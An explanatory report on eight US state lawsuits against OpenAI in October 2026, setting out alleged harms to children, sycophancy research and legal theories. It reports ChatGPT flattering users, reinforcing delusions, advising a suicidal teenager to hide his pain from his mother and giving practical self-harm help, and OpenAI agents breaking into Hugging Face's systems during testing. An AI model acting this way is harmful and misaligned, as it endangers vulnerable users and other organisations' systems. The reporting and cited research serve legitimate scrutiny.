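# Harms to children and vulnerable users alleged in the eight state lawsuits against OpenAI of October 2026

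## The eight lawsuits and what they accuse ChatGPT of

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue on behalf of the public. The eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe while it harmed children and other users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Diana Novak Jones, who broke the story for Reuters, considers this the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company, according to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

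ChatGPT is a computer program that answers messages in fluent prose on almost any subject. It is the world's most popular chatbot and holds nearly half of the American market, according to figures in the lawsuits reported by the Associated Press (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian.

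### What the states allege

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which Iowa calls a petition. In it, the plaintiff sets out what it says happened, which laws it says the defendant broke and what it wants the court to order. Its statements of fact are allegations, which no court has yet tested. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints and report that the states share the same lawyers. An allegation that appears in all eight is therefore closer to one account repeated eight times than to the findings of eight separate investigations.

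The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that users would trust it. Researchers call this agreeableness sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. The states also allege that ChatGPT coached some users, including teenagers, toward suicide and self-harm. They use "coaching" to mean replies that encourage or help a user toward harm, rather than merely fail to stop it. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions (fixed false beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them), and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Much of the alleged harm involves vulnerable users, whose age, illness, disability or crisis makes harm from a conversation more likely or more serious. Children get most of the attention, but Arkansas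 also seeks extra penalties where the victim is older or disabled. Bernard and Hendrix list lesser harms too, such as poor tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking.

Some of the individual cases come from other people's lawsuits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide. The petition also cites a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that the combination killed him. These are also allegations, and a state's repeating them does not add evidence.

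The complaints also cite OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

### The laws the states rely on

All eight suits rest on state consumer protection laws, which the attorney general can enforce against deceptive or unfair business practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their choices, whether by a false statement or by leaving out an important fact. A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the federal test that many states follow, it is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

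That choice of law makes the suits different from a family's claim over a death. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents. The states can then use a suicide or a delusion as evidence that ChatGPT was not what OpenAI said it was, although they still have to prove that OpenAI made the statements and that they were false. The disputed assurances include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, the nonprofit status that it has largely abandoned, and a pledge to put more of its computing power into safety research, which the states say it did not keep.

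The states' second, narrower charge is that OpenAI collected and used children's information without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out which users are children. Arkansas has a separate statute for this, and *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of keeping the data too long. Montana brings its data claim under state privacy law.

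The states also claim public nuisance, alleging that OpenAI endangered their residents' health. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a river. The claim does not require anyone to have read a misleading statement, and a court that accepts it can order the defendant to remove the danger. States and cities have had mixed results applying public nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling prescription opioids. OpenAI could argue that nuisance law does not cover ChatGPT either, because a chatbot is also a product. Public nuisance looks like the less certain of the two legal theories.

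The statutes and the emphasis differ from state to state. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the laws for those four states. *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (Schulz, 2026), from West Virginia's public broadcaster, covers that state's suit.

| State and court | Attorney general | Laws invoked, besides public nuisance | Harms to users | Reported by |
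|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Maricopa County Superior Court | Kris Mayes | State consumer protection law | Encouraging teenagers to share personal information, and at times discouraging them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends | Levy |
| Arkansas, Faulkner County Circuit Court | Tim Griffin | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | Encouraging suicide and self-harm, feeding delusions, bad medical advice, help in planning violence | Stan |
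| Idaho, Ada County District Court | Raúl Labrador | State consumer protection law | The shared allegations: delusions, dangerous medical advice, coaching toward harm | Stanciuc |
| Iowa, Polk County District Court | Brenna Bird | Consumer Fraud Act | Dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, coaching people to hurt others or commit suicide | Levy |
| Kansas, Shawnee County District Court | Kris Kobach | Consumer Protection Act | Paranoia and delusions, weaker critical thinking, unhealthy behavior and relationships | Carolino |
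| Montana, Lewis and Clark County District Court | Austin Knudsen | State consumer protection law; state privacy law | The shared allegations, and unlawful collection of data from teenagers and children | Stanciuc |
| Nebraska, Buffalo County District Court | Mike Hilgers | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | The same harms as Kansas | Carolino |
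| West Virginia, Mason County Circuit Court | JB McCuskey | State consumer protection laws | Danger to vulnerable users such as children, including coaching toward suicide or harm to others | Schulz |

For Kansas and Nebraska, the table lists the harms their attorneys general named when announcing the suits. Because the complaints share so much text, a harm missing from a state's row may well still appear in its complaint.

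### What the states want, and OpenAI's answer

The states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. In its 73-page complaint, Arkansas names eight OpenAI companies and seeks $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and repayment to users. The total will depend more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. A thousand violations come to $10 million, but nobody has settled whether a violation is one misleading statement or one Arkansan who relied on it.

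Arkansas also asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until the company can show that they will act in line with human values. Both requests respond to the break-ins by agents, and neither would change how ChatGPT answers a teenager in distress. Their inclusion in a consumer protection suit is a sign of how many issues the states have combined in one case.

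OpenAI first responded in a statement to the press, which appears in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a news report based on the technology newsletter Platformer. The company concedes that "no system can be perfect", points to its parental controls and other protections, and says it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry than on rules for one company. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those figures may well be right, but they don't weaken the allegations, because the cases the states describe involve a small number of people in unusually bad circumstances, and an average is very weak evidence about them.

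### Why eight suits and not one

Bird, Kobach, Hilgers and McCuskey announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol. Bird quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had recently told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She said the attorneys general refused to accept that.

Their reasons for suing separately were mostly legal. Bird said that Iowa's consumer protection law lets the attorney general act for all Iowans a company has hurt, and that because it is a state law, the case belongs in state court. Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury to decide how the state had been harmed. Kobach was impatient with Congress. He said it had more than 150 bills before it, most of which had not received a committee vote, and that waiting for a federal solution would be "foolish". McCuskey stressed that the suits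 were not meant to hold back AI.

OpenAI has to defend itself in eight courts, but the states also have to win eight times under different statutes, and a loss in one court will give the company an argument to use in the others. The group is small compared with the 42 attorneys general who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It is bipartisan, as Bird says, but Mayes is its only Democrat.

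### How the states came to sue

The lawsuits are modeled on the campaign against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credits the same consumer protection approach with winning $942 million from the company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a far larger settlement of $18 billion, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved the claims of nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children. Bernard and Hendrix see similarities to the earlier case throughout the new complaints, both in the charge that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and in the charge about children's data. The parallel is limited because other users write most of what a child reads on Facebook, while ChatGPT composes its own replies. A settlement also leaves no ruling on whether the legal theory was sound.

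States had begun taking action over chatbots before that. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In April Iowa's attorney general's office asked for approval to hire an outside law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, on a contingent fee, which is paid from whatever the state recovers. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, wrote that the state needed the firm for its investigation of OpenAI and "any resulting litigation". Iowa was therefore preparing a possible case three months before the agent break-ins that are now part of the complaints. The fee also gives private lawyers a financial interest in a large recovery. OpenAI may raise that, though it doesn't affect whether a given chat log is genuine.

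Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated June 1, names five OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants. It makes ten claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Some are based on consumer protection law, and others on negligence or strict liability. Strict liability can make a company legally responsible for a defective product without proof that it was careless. The Florida Attorney General also announced that state prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation the month before, after reviewing chat logs.

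In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers during a security test. On August 4, a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records for their offices' review. They also asked it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Arkansas, Idaho and Kansas also signed the letter, and ten weeks later they were among the eight states that sued.

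### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026 there is no reported ruling in any of the eight cases. Every allegation in them remains untested.

Florida's case is further along and suggests what may come first in the others. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court after a dispute that took up part of the summer. The ruling is encouraging for the eight states, which want local judges and juries, but it does not bind federal judges elsewhere if OpenAI tries to move those cases to federal court. On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would halt ChatGPT's development while the case runs. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the matter as still under deliberation.

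More states have sued since October 14. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, accusing them of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Bernard and Hendrix had counted nine state courts, including Florida's, with many of the same claims before them, and Texas brings the total to ten. California sued on November 16, but its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face and the testing that led to it, and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

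OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. On October 14, the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four in San Francisco. They had already filed a dozen others, many of which California's courts have joined into a single proceeding. The day before, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. British Columbia also sued the company in September.

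## Agreeableness, simulated compassion and emotional dependence

The eight states connect very different harms, from a teenager's suicide to bad tax advice, through one theory about how OpenAI built ChatGPT. Brenna Bird accused the company of doing its damage "all while pretending to be their fake friend", in a statement that *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes. The theory has four premises:

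1. ChatGPT agrees with its users too readily and imitates compassion.
2. OpenAI designed it that way to keep people using it.
3. Because of that behavior, users come to trust ChatGPT, and some come to depend on it.
4. Their trust makes a harmful reply more dangerous than the same words would be elsewhere.

There is strong evidence that ChatGPT has been too agreeable. The evidence about OpenAI's motives and about dependence is mixed, and the evidence that trust turns bad advice into injury is mostly indirect. The states may not need all four premises, since a company can usually break a consumer protection law by misleading customers even if it meant them no harm. But together, the premises make separate tragedies look like the result of one product design.

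### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is easiest to see when the user's opinion changes and the facts do not. If ChatGPT praises a student's essay when the student sounds proud of it and criticizes the same essay when the student sounds doubtful, its verdict depends on the student's mood. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to moral disputes. It described the same conflict to chatbots from each side, and in 48% of cases the chatbots told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

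Politeness and empathy are different from flattery. A polite reply can still tell the student that the argument fails halfway through. So can an empathetic one, because recognizing that someone is upset doesn't require agreeing with what they believe. Inaccuracy is also a separate fault. ChatGPT can get a date wrong without flattering anyone, and it can flatter someone with only true statements if it leaves out the unwelcome ones. OpenAI could defend a warm tone as good design much more easily than it could defend a chatbot that tells people they are right when they aren't.

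In practice, warmth and agreement are hard to separate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's text, to be warmer. One was GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT at the time. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and rejecting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Versions trained to be cold stayed about as accurate as the originals, so the warmth probably caused the extra errors, not the retraining itself.

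### How training on human ratings produces it

A language model first learns to predict text. The company then trains it on human judgments. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any reply. The company then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

Even a slight bias in the raters can grow in the last step. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 higher. Training then pushes the chatbot toward the higher score in every conversation until another part of the training counteracts it, so the chatbot can end up giving the more agreeable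 reply more than 55% of the time.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak et al., 2023) analyzed thousands of human comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. All five AI assistants tested, including products of OpenAI's competitors, were sycophantic. These findings help OpenAI by suggesting that sycophancy is a side effect of a standard method rather than a trick peculiar to ChatGPT. They also hurt the company, because they show that the risk was public knowledge well before most of the events in the lawsuits.

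### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering. Users began posting examples within hours. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT called a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

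*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version gave good results, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's required pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the positive results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

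OpenAI admitted the fault and explained its cause, which gives the states very strong support for their first premise. But the update lasted about four days, while many of the conversations behind the lawsuits went on for months, so the states have to show that the versions before and after it had the same problem to some degree.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with the earlier model to under 6%. OpenAI had written the test prompts to provoke flattery, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, but they show that sycophancy persisted after the company withdrew the April update.

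### Whether OpenAI intended it

Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong engagement, including among minors. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had already alleged in a separate suit that OpenAI wants longer conversations because they give it more data and make users more likely to buy a subscription, the Miami Herald reported.

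Some of OpenAI's choices fit that account. The programmer Simon Willison compared ChatGPT's hidden instructions before and after the April 2025 withdrawal and found that the old ones told the model to "match the user's vibe". The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that OpenAI had picked the April update from several candidates partly because users who tried it were more likely to come back each day. It also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end, after warning staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people.

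Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did not plan for its models to flatter users. By February 2025, its public rules for model behavior already included a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI also withdrew the April update within days, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted flattery. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it judges success by whether people get what they came for, not by time spent.

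The record clearly shows that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be warm and wanted people to return to it. OpenAI probably did not intend ChatGPT to be sycophantic. The more plausible charge is that it was careless, because it knew those aims could lead to flattery and did too little to check for it. Carelessness is easier to prove than manipulation but makes a less dramatic case for a jury.

### Trust and dependence

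People trust a sycophantic chatbot more than one that isn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

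The same research fits poorly with the part of the theory about compassion. The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone, and the chatbot influenced people's judgments about equally whether it wrote like a warm human or like a machine. People were swayed by being told they were right. Warmth may still matter in training, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to be warmer also makes it agree with users more. But if a court asks which feature misleads users, agreement is a better answer than sympathetic phrasing.

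Users show a similar preference in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated the troubling conversations higher than the rest. A company that trains on such ratings therefore rewards some of the conversations it should most want to prevent.

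Emotional dependence, as distinct from trust, means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that its absence causes distress or other relationships suffer. The best experiment on it, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), gives the states' case limited support. It randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks, and to have personal, practical or open-ended conversations. OpenAI researchers took part in the project.

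Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The assignments had small effects, and one result contradicts the theory, because people assigned personal conversations became slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent than those who chose their own subjects. The participants were adults, so the study doesn't show how ChatGPT affects a 14-year-old.

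Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's inner workings to make it act more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user, and followed about 3,500 people for up to a month. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. A month of use did not measurably improve people's psychological or social health, even though they still wanted to talk to the chatbot. This study is the best evidence that a company can raise or lower attachment by design, though it did not test ChatGPT.

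Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Participants felt better mainly because they felt heard. These effects were measured over a single session or a week of daily sessions, so they don't rule out harm to a minority who use a chatbot for hours every day.

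Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analyzed more than three million conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. Many of them may be fine, because attachment isn't an injury and OpenAI relied on software to guess users' feelings from their messages.

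Users' attachment to GPT-4o became obvious when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025. Users protested, some describing it as losing a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

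Regulators were concerned about possible harms before the states sued. Open Magazine connects the suits to an inquiry into AI companions that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, began in September 2025. The inquiry required OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions. The Iowa Attorney General had also stated in an earlier document that sycophantic and delusional replies had hurt both vulnerable people and people with no prior vulnerabilities. The incidents listed there include poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. Such a list can show that harm occurs, but not how often, or how many of those people would have been harmed without a chatbot.

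### Whether trust makes a bad reply more dangerous

It seems obvious that people are more likely to follow advice from someone they trust, but researchers can't test this with dangerous advice because no ethics board would let them randomly assign people to receive it. The experiment on personal conflicts is a milder substitute, and it measured what participants said they would do rather than what they did.

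Chatbots can also influence people by disagreeing with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to a chatbot that argued against those theories. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Trust can also help patients. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave some of 210 adults with psychiatric symptoms access to a purpose-built therapy chatbot. Users with depression improved considerably more than a comparison group on a waiting list, and they reported a bond with the chatbot similar to what patients report with human therapists.

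So trust probably makes bad replies more dangerous and good ones more useful. Clinicians supervised the therapy chatbot, which had a narrow purpose, while ChatGPT will discuss almost anything at any hour, usually with nobody watching. This makes the fourth premise plausible, but the states will have to support it with individual chat logs, and each case will involve questions about what else was going on in that person's life.

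### Long conversations and memory

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, which may be the most useful admission for the states. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company over their 16-year-old son's suicide, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked.

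The likely reason is that ChatGPT produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far. At first, that text is mostly OpenAI's instructions and a message or two from the user. After several hundred messages, it is mostly the user's version of events and ChatGPT's earlier agreement with it, and language models tend to continue in the manner of the text they are given. A conversation can also become too long for the model to process at once, in which case early messages, including warning signs, may drop out.

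Models also do worse at ordinary tasks when users give the details over several messages instead of all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville, 2025) found an average drop in performance of 39% across 15 leading models. The tasks included programming and arithmetic, so the result is evidence of a general weakness but doesn't measure whether safeguards fail.

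Memory extends the problem beyond a single conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, starting with paying customers. It soon acknowledged that memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave several models a summary of each person. With the summary, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with users 45% more often when it should not have. The sample was small, and the size of the effect varied widely between models.

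People who talk to ChatGPT for hours are more likely to be isolated, distressed or obsessed with an idea, so the safeguards were weakest for the people who most needed them. If OpenAI knew about this weakness for some time before August 2025 and kept describing ChatGPT as safe, the states can point to a specific fact it left out to support their charge of deception.

### Secrets from parents

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT invites teenagers to confide personal details and sometimes discourages them from telling a parent, a friend or the authorities, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

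The accusation that ChatGPT advises teenagers not to tell anyone else about their problems is much more serious than the accusation that it invites them to share personal information. A chatbot that asks a follow-up question about a bad day at school is inviting personal information, but so would any decent listener. The invitation is more troubling if OpenAI keeps the answer, which is part of the states' separate claim about children's data. Advising a teenager not to tell anyone else can cut off the people best placed to help. The Raine family alleges that this happened to their son. ChatGPT reportedly told him it was "wise" not to open up to his mother about his pain.

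Many teenagers confide in AI companions. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). About a third of those who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of a person. The survey covered many products, and it can't show whether the companions discouraged anyone from talking to a parent. Some of these teenagers may have had nobody else they were willing to tell.

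Discretion is also right in some cases, such as when a parent is hurting the child, but even then a good reply would point to another adult. The allegation does not establish how often ChatGPT has instead steered children away from adults. OpenAI's chat logs could show this, as could a test in which researchers pose as teenagers and count the replies that steer them toward or away from an adult. If the pattern is real, it would be among the hardest of the allegations for OpenAI to excuse, since no parent who read the company's assurances would have expected it.

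### Critical thinking

Kansas and Nebraska also allege that ChatGPT damages critical thinking. Nebraska's announcement, published in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), refers to "a growing body of research" but names no study. The experiments described here are therefore best read as independent tests of the states' theory rather than as evidence the states cited.

In the most relevant study, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungur and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with math practice. Students with a chatbot resembling ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints and held back the answers. They did 127% better in practice,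 and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar tool with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Among those with the assistant, programmers who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it do the work.

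The study that attracted the most press, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), is weaker. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the least connectivity between brain regions, and 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from an essay they had just written. However, only 18 of the 54 participants returned for the last session, and lower brain activity during an easier task is not brain damage.

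A chatbot can also teach well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) compared lessons from a specially designed AI tutor with active classroom teaching for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time.

These results support a narrower allegation than the one the states make. Students who let a chatbot do their work learn less of the material, but none of the experiments shows a lasting loss of the general ability to think critically. According to AsiaOne, Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media points out that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so even brief use can have a large effect. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's figure of under 15 minutes of use a day, but that harm comes from getting answers too easily and has little to do with false compassion.

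### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has changed much of what the states complain about. After the April 2025 failure, it promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including sycophancy, as reasons to block a release. In August 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. That October, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5. Its automated grading found that the new version behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing.

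These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the tests and defined what counted as a good reply. The 50% figure is for GPT-5, which OpenAI had already introduced as less sycophantic two months earlier. The commercial pressure also remained. A week after launching GPT-5, the company made it warmer because users found it too formal, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls. AsiaOne notes that every incident in the states' complaints may date from before then, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Later fixes don't cancel penalties for earlier deception, but a judge has less reason to order changes that OpenAI has already made. To win such an order, the states will need evidence about the version that teenagers use now.

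## Coaching toward suicide and self-harm

Suicide is the most serious harm the eight states allege, but nearly all the public detail about it comes from earlier lawsuits by families. The fullest record concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The exchanges his parents have published are strong evidence that ChatGPT gave a suicidal teenager practical help and advised him not to involve his family. There is much less evidence that it told anyone outright to die. Newer models do better on most tests but still have serious failures.

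### What the eight complaints allege

All eight states allege that ChatGPT coached users toward self-harm. The Associated Press first attributed the allegation to Iowa's petition, in Levy's article, and a day later to the lawsuits in general. Stan reported that Arkansas alleges OpenAI knew of the danger while selling the chatbot as suitable for teenagers. Opsahl reported that Iowa alleges OpenAI failed to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use the product. Idaho's complaint lists "lost loved ones" among the harms from OpenAI's conduct. The sentence, quoted by AsiaOne, also covers cyberattacks and doesn't say who died.

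Iowa's complaint is the only one of the eight that news reports connect to a particular suicide. It cites a suit by parents whom Opsahl doesn't name but who are almost certainly the Raines, whose suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI and is the best known. Florida's separate suit names Adam Raine as an illustration of the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal.

The states' allegations also cover more than coaching. Bernard and Hendrix summarize them as "promoting, assisting with, or failing to discourage" violence and suicide. Failing to discourage a suicide is much less serious than promoting one, and OpenAI will want courts to distinguish between the two.

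### Five grades of coaching

The alleged replies fall into five grades, from the least serious to the most:

1. Failing to refer the user to help. The user mentions suicide, and the chatbot carries on without pointing to a doctor, another person or a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the United States can call or text at any hour.
2. Validating despair. The chatbot agrees that the user's situation is hopeless, or that wanting to die makes sense.
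3. Discouraging contact with family or friends. The chatbot advises the user to hide these feelings, or presents itself as a better listener than the people around them.
4. Giving practical help. The chatbot explains a method, comments on a plan or helps to write a farewell note.
5. Urging the act. The chatbot tells the user to go ahead.

Giving practical help with suicide or self-harm is clearly coaching in the states' sense, and so is urging it. Discouraging a user from contacting other people is coaching in most cases, because another person is often the best protection a suicidal user has. Validating despair is the hardest to classify, because a good counselor also tells suicidal people that their pain is real. It becomes coaching when the reply goes on to accept death as a reasonable answer to that pain. Failing to refer a user to help isn't coaching, although it could still make one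 of OpenAI's safety claims false.

American courts have differed on when encouraging suicide can be punished. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court considered the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and encouraged strangers to kill themselves. The court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects encouraging or advising suicide, but that the state may punish assisting it, which can include giving instructions. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

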